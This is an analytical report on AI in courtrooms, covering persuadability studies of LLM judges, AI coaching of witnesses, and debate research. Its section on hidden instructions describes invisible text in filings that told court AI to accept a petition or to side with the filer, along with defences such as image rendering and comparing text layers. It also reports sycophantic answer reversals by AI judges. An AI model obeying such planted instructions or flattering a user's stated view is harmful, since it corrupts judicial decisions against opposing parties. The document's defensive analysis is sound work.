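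In Arizona, Stacey Wales made an AI video of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, which was played at the sentencing of the driver who had shot him dead in a road-rage incident. Wales wrote the script, in which the AI version of Pelkey spoke of forgiveness, although she herself wanted the maximum sentence. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested, though nobody can tell whether the video affected the sentence.

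The Arizona video seems more troubling than the New York avatar, although the National Law Review calls the video rather harmless and the avatar more sinister. Dewald should have told the judges about the avatar, but it presented his own arguments and he was there to answer questions. The Arizona video attributed new words to a dead man, whom nobody could question, and used his face and voice to give them emotional force. It might have moved the judge just as much even if Pelkey would never have said such things. Sentencing hearings traditionally give victims' families wide freedom, and no jury was present, but the same video would be far more dangerous at a trial where jurors were deciding who had started the fight.

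### Live coaching

An advocate can also receive AI help while speaking. LawNext (2026) describes Live Assist, a feature that transcribes a deposition and continuously compares what people say with the record. Murray (2026), in *Real-Time AI Advocacy*, imagines a lawyer asking AI to find an inconsistency in an expert's report, then to draw a bar chart with the discrepancy in red. Work that used to take days would take minutes. This is much like having a quick assistant at the table, and it can make a trial more accurate by catching false statements while the witness can still explain them.

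Coaching a witness is different because a witness's answers are evidence of what that person remembers. At a trial in London in January 2026, Laimonas Jakstys, who claimed to be the rightful director of a property company, wore smart glasses while giving evidence. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) reports that his long pauses made opposing counsel suspicious. When he took the glasses off, a voice came from his phone. The Law Gazette reports that he had repeatedly called a contact saved as "abra kadabra", once three minutes before he was due to testify, and that he described the contact as a taxi driver. He suggested that the voice was ChatGPT. According to Legal Futures' *High Court*, the judge did not believe him and found that the call had continued during his evidence.

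The coach in that case was evidently a person. An AI coach could answer faster, leaving shorter pauses, and a witness might need to hear only a word or two. Jakstys also had extra time to listen because he was using an interpreter.

### Labels and bans

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but it does little to protect the listener from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-made did not make them less persuasive. The Arizona judge also knew that the video he was watching was AI-generated. Disclosure is still useful because it lets the opposing party ask who wrote the words and what the writer left out.

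New York has banned smart glasses from all state courthouses since 20 July 2026. Barry (2026), in *Prohibition Against Smart Glasses in Court Facilities*, applies the ban to lawyers, witnesses and court staff, and gives secret recording, not coaching, as the reason. Bonk (2026), in *England and Wales ban Meta Glasses from courtrooms*, reports that England and Wales banned them from courtrooms in August. Koever (2026), in *Warum deutsche Gerichte Smart Glasses nicht verbieten*, reports that Germany's justice ministries consider their existing rules sufficient, and also mentions whispered prompts as a risk.

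These bans do not stop someone from using a hidden earpiece, or a witness from reading AI advice off a screen while testifying by video. A better rule would depend on whether a person is testifying or arguing. Witnesses should have no live help except interpreters and disability aids, and witnesses in important disputes should testify in person. Advocates could use live AI if both sides have it. Self-represented litigants, who do both, could consult AI while arguing but not while testifying.

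Courts could require litigants to get permission before using an avatar. A court might reasonably let a litigant with a speech disability use a synthetic voice to read their own argument, but it would have no similar reason to let a large company replace its lawyer with an attractive avatar chosen to please the jury.

### Profiling judges and jurors

Lawyers have long studied judges, but an AI system can read everything a judge has written and frame an argument in the terms that judge prefers. This is mostly legitimate, because a judge's earlier reasoning is a good guide to what the judge considers a sound argument. It becomes manipulation when the system looks for weaknesses unrelated to the merits of the case, such as the time of day when the judge gets impatient.

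Simulation makes such weaknesses easier to find. Zheng and Fraser mention programs that imitate the lawyers, jury and judge in a case. A party could try a thousand closing arguments on a simulated jury and use the one that wins most often, without asking why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar method in their 2025 study, in which a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts for each reply. Across two open models, one small and one large, this moved people's views a further 2.3 points on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

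France has the strictest rule on analysing judges. Since 2019, reusing judges' names from published rulings to analyse or predict their decisions has been a crime there, punishable by up to five years in prison. The ban prevents some manipulation, but it also prevents researchers from exposing a biased judge, and it may not stop a rich party from doing the analysis privately.

Jurors need more protection because they did not choose a public role. American lawyers may generally look at a juror's public social media but may not contact the juror, and the Constitution forbids them to remove jurors because of race or sex. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares software with human jury consultants at predicting how jurors lean. Such software could lead a lawyer to remove jurors of one race, perhaps unknowingly, by relying on their postcode or favourite music.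 Courts could allow both sides to use only jurors' answers to a court questionnaire and require them to disclose any software they use to choose jurors. Personalisation had a small effect in the larger experiments, which suggests that such limits are less urgent than equal access, though nobody has tested AI that has read the record of a judge's entire career.

### Equal tools and written reasons

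A court could offer a capable AI assistant to any party who lacks one, with access to the case file and confidentiality guaranteed by law. In the invented example, this would raise the start-up's chance from 44 percent back to 70 percent if the assistant matched the seller's system. The court's assistant would probably be weaker than a platform trained for months on a single case, but much of the benefit may come from having any good system. The court would have to keep the assistant separate from the tools that advise the judge, which can also be unduly persuaded.

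Requiring written reasons makes a judge connect each finding to evidence and gives the losing party something to appeal. It is a weaker check on persuasion than it appears, because people can sincerely give reasons that did not cause their decision. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors and divided the blame for harm involving an AI system by percentage. They later learned of a legal rule under which a small change in those percentages could greatly change what the victim received. Few changed their findings in response, and those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule.

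A judge misled by a clever brief might likewise write a convincing opinion, especially if the brief supplies the wording. Judges could reduce this risk by drafting their findings from the exhibits before rereading the briefs, and by stating the loser's best argument in terms the loser would accept. Juries in most American trials give no reasons, but federal judges can already ask them to answer specific factual questions instead of naming a winner. In the data dispute, the judge might ask whether the file contained any data, so that even jurors charmed by the seller's story would have to answer that question.

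## Influence on the AI tools that courts use

Suppose the judge in the data dispute asks an AI system to summarise both sides' briefs before the judge reads them. The seller can now try to influence the system as well as the judge, and the system may be easier to influence. The seller could write the kind of brief that such systems tend to favour, or hide instructions for the system in the file. The harm depends on what the judge uses the system for and how carefully the judge checks its output.

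### What judges and arbitrators use AI for

Saxena reported in April 2026 that over 60 percent of American federal judges had used AI at least once in their work, including judges who tried a chatbot once and gave up. AI use in state courts is harder to measure. A survey of 135 judges in San Diego County got replies from only 10 to 12 percent. Most did not want to discuss AI, and several who had tried it had stopped because it gave them inaccurate information.

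Courts use AI for both administrative and judicial tasks, according to a review by Daniel Ho of Stanford and Helena Lyng-Olsen described in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). Harvard Law School lists research, case summaries and, in some cases, decisions among the uses, and notes that Brazil, with an estimated backlog of 80 million cases, increasingly relies on AI. According to Suttle's *Judge Dread?* (2026), German regional courts are working with IBM on systems whose functions include drafting judgments, and the British government plans AI assistants for "research and case analysis" in the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes.

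Some judges have asked AI directly about the law. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and said in his opinion that he had done so. Their answers did not decide the case, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Another federal appeals judge, Edith Jones, has since warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

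Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further than the courts in using AI. The American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator. Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying the idea is "to let the AI lead", while a human reviews and validates the output. Quebec courts have annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely drafted by AI.

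### Fifteen cases that divided appeal judges

The best evidence on how easily an advocate can sway such systems comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The study used 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Because senior judges disagreed about each case, both sides presumably had respectable arguments, and nobody can say for certain which answer was right.

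Four AI models of differing ability acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave an AI judge the facts and one argument for each side, each from a different advocate, and asked which side should win. They ran 24,000 trials with 20 judges, some of which were the same model using different amounts of reasoning.

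Chance determined which advocate argued which side, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. A judge that ignored the advocates' skill would let each of them win about half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The score runs from 0 to 0.5. If a strong advocate beats a weak one in 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. To get an overall score, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences for all pairs and divide by twice the total number of trials. If two more pairs of advocates, with 100 trials each, split them 60 to 40 and 50 to 50, the overall score is (50 + 20 + 0)/600, or about 0.12.

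Doubling the score makes it easier to interpret. A judge that sided with the stronger advocate in 24 percent of trials regardless of the merits, and decided the rest purely on the merits, would score 0.12. Scores near zero mean little because the formula counts a departure from an even split in either direction. With 100 trials per pair, luck alone would give a judge that could not be persuaded a score of about 0.04.

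All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Their overall scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 percent of the time. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won 63 to 90 percent of the time. The table gives results for eight of the judges when the advocates had seen only the facts of the case. The last two columns come from follow-up tests, described below.

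| AI judge | Overall score | Stronger advocate's wins, most uneven pair | Answer changed when order reversed | Answer changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 0.11 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
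| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.20 | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 0.20 | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The last two columns are for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5 nano has the lowest overall persuadability score in the table and is probably the worst judge in it. When the researchers presented the same two arguments in the opposite order, it changed its answer 58 percent of the time, about as often as if it had answered at random. It seems to have resisted the better advocate only because it couldn't identify which one was better. The large commercial models had similar scores but changed their answers much less often. A court that chose its software by the persuadability score alone could therefore buy a model that judges almost at random.

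Order also mattered for better models. Of the 20 judges, three consistently favoured the party that came first and five the party that came second. Even the steadiest judge changed its answer in 11 percent of trials, although the facts and the law stayed the same.

The final column comes from a test in which the AI judge first decided a case without hearing any arguments, and then saw only an argument for the side it had ruled against. Courts also often hear only one side in debt cases. The large commercial models mostly kept their first answers, while the open models, which courts may prefer because they can run them on their own computers, usually changed theirs. When the researchers also reminded each model of its first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in 55 percent of trials instead of 11 percent. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree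 with the user. A judge who asks an assistant for its view and then objects may get that same objection back as advice.

### Legal substance, style and number of arguments

A judge who cannot be persuaded is also a bad judge, because hearing the parties would then be pointless. So it matters what persuaded these models. If the better advocate won by raising a legal point that the model had missed, the hearing worked as it should.

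Some of the effect did come from legal substance. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, which would be unlikely by chance, but usually by a small margin. The AI judges also tended to be easier to persuade on American law, which they probably know best, than on Irish law. This suggests they were responding to legal points they could recognise, although with only five cases per country, the difference may come from the cases themselves.

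Three of the AI judges (two versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1) significantly favoured the side that made fewer points, while five smaller or open models favoured the side that made more. Arguments based mainly on a law's wording did better than those based mainly on its purpose, perhaps because advocates appeal to purpose when the wording is against them.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was better in only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate did. AI judges may therefore favor arguments that lawyers would not, and a party could learn to write such arguments.

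The study has no equivalent results for human judges, so it cannot show that AI is more persuadable than they are. All its cases were close, which is where a skilled advocate should matter most, and advocates might have much less influence in clear cases. On the other hand, the researchers told the advocates to be honest, so the study didn't test what an advocate willing to mislead could do.

Even if AI and human judges were, on average, equally persuadable, the AI judges would be easier to exploit. A lawyer gets one chance to persuade a particular human judge. If a court uses a commercially available model, a party can test hundreds of drafts on the same model and file the one that does best. That draft may then work in every court that uses the model.

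### Clear rules and changing answers

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have found that AI judges can follow the law very strictly. In *Judge AI*, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant seemed did not. *Silicon Formalism* gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A car passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life. The judge had to choose between applying Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which did not.

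Some judges received a version set in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others received one set in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 percent, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent. The human judges gave the expected answer 52 percent of the time.

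The gap overstates how badly the judges did. About four-fifths of them had the South Dakota version, whose flexible standard arguably permits either answer. The judges gave the expected answer in 22 of 48 cases under that standard, compared with 10 of 13 under Wyoming's rule. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Some may have disliked the cap, since 31 percent of them applied it, while the expected answers would have applied it in 46 percent of cases. GPT-5 never departed from the law to help the injured passenger. Posner and Saran note that judges who depart from a harsh rule may be doing part of their job.

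In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, law professor Jonathan Choi tested models on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions of legal interpretation. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Choi found the answers depended considerably on the wording, across various models and methods. The paper's own experiment used 138 insurance disputes and nine ways of putting each question, such as ending it with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Slight changes like this could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers matched those of ordinary people only moderately well at best. The researchers warn that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity to wording.

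Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) likewise argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Much of the evidence for instability comes from older or smaller models, and GPT-5 kept its perfect score after a change to the prompt. But the file in that case included the governing rule and the precedents. Choi's questions and the 15 split appeals were harder, and even good models were inconsistent on the appeals. AI judges therefore seem most reliable where the law is clearest, and human judges need the least help in those cases.

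### Hidden instructions in Brazil and Connecticut

Prompt injection requires no skill at argument. In 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers who had put invisible text in a petition. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* explains that the text told the court's AI systems to review the petition but not to challenge it, whatever their other instructions. The court found the command and treated it as an attempt to manipulate its AI.

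In the other case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* in Connecticut, Matthew Elliott is representing himself in a suit against the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a July 2026 filing contained nearly invisible text telling any AI system that read it to agree with him. Someone at the court noticed that two of his documents had more blank space than his others and examined them. After that, Elliott filed more hidden text, this time jokes and a link to a SpongeBob clip.

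Judge Walter Spader Jr. wrote that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, but that this did not excuse the instructions. He compared the tactic to arranging secret messages to a juror, because the other side could neither hear nor answer them. He also praised honest use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer. He let the lawsuit continue but required Elliott to file on paper instead of electronically.

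Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an audit. He said that either no AI would read it and nothing would happen, or an AI would respond and reveal that the court was using one. This leaves out the dangerous possibility that an AI follows the text and nobody notices. His point about the sanction was better, because faint text on paper can get back into the court's computers when a clerk scans it.

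When 404 Media gave the filing to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the instructions and ignored them. This is encouraging, but it is one attempt against one model, and a determined attacker would keep rewording the instruction until a version worked. The court found the text in both known cases, and other attempts may have gone unnoticed. Opposing lawyers face the same risk, because their AI tools read the same files.

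### Protecting the court's software

In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel explains that hidden text works because a PDF can contain both a picture of the page and a separate layer of text. A person looks at the picture, while software often reads the text. A court can remove most invisible text by making an image of each page as it appears on the screen and giving only the image to its AI system. Faint text may survive if the software is more sensitive than the eye. The court should also keep the original file, because blind readers' software needs the text layer.

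The court can also compare the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. Differences can have innocent causes. Schlegel mentions failed redactions and leftover boilerplate, and software also misreads scanned pages, so a clerk should check the file before anyone accuses the filer. Searching only for commands would miss a lot of hidden text. Mintz cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés in which about 1 percent contained hidden material meant to influence screening software, and over 90 percent of that material was invented skills and experience rather than instructions. A litigant could hide extra facts or citations in the same way.

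Neither method stops a visible instruction that nobody reads, such as a sentence on page 140 of an exhibit. Courts should therefore limit what the software can do. If it can only write summaries, a successful injection produces a bad summary, but if it can also reject filings or reschedule hearings, the injection could make it do those things too.

For ordinary persuasion, a court could run each model twice with the arguments in opposite orders, and withhold the recommendation if the answers differ. In cases like the 15 split appeals, the court would have withheld the steadiest model's recommendation about 11 percent of the time. This check takes only one extra run per model and removes most of the effect of order. But it does little to make the models less persuadable, because the stronger advocate can win in both orders. Adding different models is of limited help, since the AI judges all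 tended to disfavor the same advocate and their agreement might only reflect a shared bias.

It would be more useful for the judge to ask the models for an answer from the facts alone, before they see any briefs. If the answer changes after they read the briefs, the judge can check whether the winning brief raised a legal point the models had missed or only gave better wording to a point they had already considered.

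Suttle and Lillis want anyone evaluating a legal AI tool to measure and disclose its persuadability, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*. Courts should demand this score before buying a tool, but it isn't enough on its own. GPT-5 nano's score would look excellent to a court that hadn't seen its results on argument order, and a supplier could lower a model's score by training it to pay less attention to what the parties say. The scores also depend on which advocates and cases the testers chose, so an eviction court needs results from eviction cases, with arguments written by tenants themselves tested against those of landlords' lawyers.

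Courts could also show the parties whatever the AI system tells the judge and let each side correct it in a page or less. This follows from Spader's principle that whatever influences a decision should be open to reply. The seller could not benefit from a slanted summary if the start-up could point out what the summary omitted. The extra page takes time, though. A self-represented litigant may also miss an omission that a lawyer would catch, so the court should not rely on the parties to find every error.

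All these measures are weaker than having the judge read the filings. A judge who has read both briefs can see when a summary has left out the start-up's best argument, whatever caused the omission. But many courts adopted AI because their judges did not have time to read everything.

### When human review becomes a formality

Officials usually promise that a human will make the final decision. Suttle told Legal Futures that a tool for research and case analysis may still shape that decision, especially when the judge is short of time. A judge with 100 cases in a four-hour morning has 2.4 minutes for each, and if there is already a finished draft, the easiest thing to do is sign it.

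Errors in AI-drafted rulings are harder to notice when the drafts are well written. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The judges who read the draft rulings found serious errors, and noted that one draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Those models are now old, and mistakes will become rarer as drafts improve. Reviewers who seldom find mistakes will probably stop looking for them.

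Saxena reports that in March 2026 a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted. The reprimand gives judges a reason to check citations, but it is much harder to show that a judge failed to think about a recommendation.

A court can measure whether its judges are reviewing an AI system's drafts by having experienced judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. Suppose these judges disagree with the system in 10 percent of cases, while judges who start from its drafts change the result in only 1 percent. Then about nine in ten of the results that an independent judge would have changed are going through unchanged. In some of those cases, either answer would be reasonable, but a gap that large would suggest that the review is mostly a formality.

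A judge who writes down a tentative decision before seeing the AI's recommendation can compare the two. In the American Arbitration Association's service, the human instead starts from what the AI produced. That may be acceptable between companies that chose the service because it is cheap and fast, but it is harder to defend in a court, where the defendant usually had no choice about being there.

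### What a right to a human judge would guarantee

The most useful version of a right to a human judge would require a named judge to read the main filings, reach and explain their own conclusion, and tell the parties what any AI system contributed. The weakest version would guarantee only a human signature, which would offer little protection if the judge signed whatever the software drafted. The strongest would keep AI out of the case entirely, including tools that find precedents or catch forged citations.

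Europe is moving in roughly this direction. Under the EU's AI Act, AI that helps judges research and apply the law counts as high-risk, and people should make the final decisions. However, the National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Suttle notes that Irish guidelines for judges caution against relying on AI for legal analysis.

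Such a right would be hard to enforce. Courts normally protect the privacy of judges' deliberations, so a losing party cannot ask the judge how long they spent on the briefs. An appeal court could instead check whether the written reasons address the loser's main argument. It could also treat a judge's failure to disclose that AI drafted the ruling as grounds for a new hearing.

The better argument for the right is about accountability, not accuracy. Voters and elected officials have some control over who becomes a judge, and people can criticise a judge's choices and, in serious cases, remove the judge. The right would not guarantee a more accurate decision, since the federal judges in the Kansas and Nebraska case gave the expected answer only about half the time, and a skilled human advocate can sway a human judge too. Posner argues that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced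 its decision, but he acknowledges that this is also true of human judges, so it cannot be the whole case against AI. His preference for human judges is clearest when the two sides are evenly matched. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that in such disputes he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

This argument is strong when someone may lose their home or children, but weaker when the dispute is over a $900 deposit. A tenant who would have to wait 18 months for a human judge might sensibly prefer an AI decision tomorrow. The law could allow that choice if people keep the right to a fresh hearing before a human judge who hasn't seen the AI's decision. It should also require them to choose after the dispute has begun. Otherwise landlords and sellers would put a waiver of the right to a human judge in their standard contracts, as many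 American companies already do with arbitration, and most people would give up that right without knowing they had it.

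## Limits on the form and length of argument

Judges can read the main filings themselves only if they are short enough, and filings are getting longer. Jacob Waage, the chief judge of a court in Frederiksberg, Denmark, thinks a minor dispute over a faulty car should need a document of three or four pages. Colliander (2026), in *120 sidor om en trasig bil*, reports that such documents now run up to 120 pages, with long summaries of judgments and passages on human rights, and that Danish judges suspect they are written with AI. Trials could take 50 percent longer as a result. Justice Paquette of the Superior Court of Quebec also sees longer filings from self-represented litigants, according to Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*.

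Courts can reject the worst documents individually. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called ‘AI slop’*, describes an Australian judge who refused to accept a pleading in an insurance case, calling it highly repetitive and difficult to follow. But someone has to read a document to find these faults. The alternative is a restricted argument format, a rule that limits the length, structure, order or content of a party's arguments.

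### Limits that courts already impose

The simplest limit is on length. In December 2016, the standard limit for a main brief in the US federal appeals courts fell from 14,000 words to 13,000, as Roberts explains in *New Word Limits For Federal Appellate Briefs*. A reply brief can be half as long. The Seventh Circuit's *2016 appellate rule changes* set the limit for a motion at 5,200 words.

Lawyers have long tried to get around such limits. JCPC's *Informal consultation on word limits for written cases*, from the UK's highest judges, says that some lawyers treat a 50-page limit as a target and adjust margins and font sizes to fit more in. The judges were considering a limit of 30 pages and 12,000 words. In an order published by FindLaw, an American appeals judge struck out a brief because its author had left citations out of the word count. Proceed Legal's *Murder Your Darlings* describes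 a 2015 patent case, *Pi-Net v. JPMorgan Chase*, in which the court dismissed an appeal because the brief broke the word limit by running words together so that software would count several as one.

Speech has limits as well. The US Supreme Court normally gives each side half an hour.

Standard forms put the same information in the same place in every case. In English disputes over money after a divorce, the parties must file a standard case summary and a schedule of assets, both with page limits, according to Mackrell's *The changes to court bundles are nearly here*. *PD 27A Redux* explains that since March 2026 the electronic file for a family hearing has also been limited to 350 pages unless a judge permits more.

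In American federal courts, a complaint must set out its claims in numbered paragraphs, each limited as far as practicable to a single set of circumstances. The defendant must admit each allegation, deny it, or state that it lacks the knowledge to do either. If the defendant does not deny an allegation, the court treats it as admitted, unless it concerns the amount of damages. In the data dispute, the seller would probably admit that it received $90,000 and deny that the folder was empty, so neither party would need to prove the payment.

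Under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may also simplify the issues and remove frivolous claims before trial. The final pretrial order then controls what the parties may argue, and the judge may change it only to prevent manifest injustice.

These rules help, but a word limit alone allows many claims. A 13,000-word brief with one claim every 40 words contains 325 claims.

### How length protects a false claim

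Suppose a brief makes n factual claims, of which f are false, and the judge has time to check k of them, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false claim is

1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only true claims. With 20 claims, two of them false, and five checks, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible samples contain no false claim. The judge therefore catches at least one about 45 percent of the time. With 100 claims, still with two false, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The judge would have to check 26 claims to get it back to 45 percent.

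An AI system can add those 80 true but pointless claims in seconds. If the added claims are instead false as often as the original ones, the long brief contains ten false claims, and a judge who checks five claims has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, only slightly lower than with the short brief. But the judge finds half a false claim on average in either case, which leaves 1.5 undetected in the short brief and 9.5 in the long one.

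The result is very different if the opponent chooses what the judge checks. Suppose the start-up recognises each false claim in the seller's brief with probability q, independently of the others, and the judge checks whatever the start-up points out. The chance of exposing at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^f.

If q, the opponent's chance of recognising each false claim, is 70 percent and the brief contains two false claims, the opponent has a 91 percent chance of recognising at least one, whether the brief makes 20 claims or 100. Length still matters indirectly, because reading 100 claims takes time and a tired opponent will recognise fewer of the false ones. If q falls to 20 percent, as it easily could for a self-represented litigant without a good AI tool, the chance of recognising at least one is only 36 percent, which is worse than with five random checks of a 20-claim brief.

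### When rivalry brings out the facts

Adversarial procedure assumes that two rivals will between them tell the judge everything important. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this is true. The parties in its model give the decision-maker verifiable information, so they can leave things out but cannot lie.

A sophisticated judge who knows what information exists, and what each party wants, may need to hear from only one party. If a seller could easily prove that its file contained data but does not, the judge should assume that the file was empty. The seller then has to disclose any evidence more favorable to it than that assumption. A less informed judge does not know what is missing. Competition between the parties does not generally solve this, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to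 mention whatever the other would like to omit.

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) adds a limit on how much the judge can hear. Suppose five records bear equally on the data dispute: the server log, the network record, the cloud host's record, the emails and the invoice. Each favours one side, and the side with at least three should win. Both parties know what every record shows. The judge knows none of this and must pick a winner after hearing at most two arguments in total. A party may cite only records that actually favour it.

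There are 32 possible combinations of records. If the judge believes the start-up whenever it can cite any two records, the result is wrong in ten of them. Better rules do much better:

| Format | Fewest wrong results out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Both sides make one argument at the same time | 5 on average |
| One side makes two arguments and the other is silent | 4 |
| One side makes an argument and the other answers it | 3 |

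Letting one side answer the other helps the judge, who can also learn from what the answer leaves out. Under the best rule, if the start-up cites the server log, the seller can win only by answering with the network record. If the seller answers with the invoice instead, the judge infers that the network record also favours the start-up, and so learns about three records from two arguments.

The best rule is too strange for a real court, though, because it needs an arbitrary list of acceptable answers to each argument. Glazer and Rubinstein think practical rules have to use categories that people find natural. In their example with five cities, a simple rule requires a debater to answer an argument about a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and an argument about any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule leads to seven mistakes, while a comparably simple rule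 for a single speaker leads to only four, so allowing an answer no longer helps.

In a different format from the same paper, the judge always reaches the right verdict. One side lists three records that it says are in its favour, and the other side wins if it can show that one of them is not. The first side can always find three favourable records if it deserves to win, and never can otherwise. The judge looks at one record at most. This works because the opponent knows what every record shows, but in a lawsuit the opponent often does not.

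### AI debate as help for a weaker judge

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped defending a lie would be harder than exposing one. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

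They also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power could decide problems far too hard for it to solve alone. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns one small step that the judge can check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge then has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most

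log₂(s) + 3

bits, a bit being a single 0 or 1. For about a million steps, this is 23 bits: 20 that identify the disputed step, and three that give its two inputs and its output. Doubling the length of the argument adds only one bit of reading. Length is therefore almost harmless to the judge if the opponent can find the error.

### Errors that nobody can find

An opponent cannot always find the error in a long argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges and found that the dishonest side could often build an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but it is so long that neither knows which step fails.

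One of their examples uses a very large number known to be the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and so can reply only that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart.

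An AI system could give a court an estimate of lost profits that depends on 100 assumptions, one of which is badly wrong. An opponent with no idea where to look has a 1 percent chance of finding the error with a single check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The prover must then dispute a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins, so an argument too tangled for anyone to check no longer succeeds. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.

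The method's drawback is that it rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion depends delicately on many uncertain steps, the estimator can defeat the argument by doubting each step a little. Courts already do something similar through the burden of proof. Suppose the start-up's expert relies on 30 independent steps, each 97 percent likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 percent, so the argument would fall short of the civil standard even if every step were in fact correct.

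### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early debate experiments. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. From 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could see everything, so part of it probably came from debaters finding useful quotations. This is still relevant to a judge who is allowed to read a 10,000-page file but does not have time.

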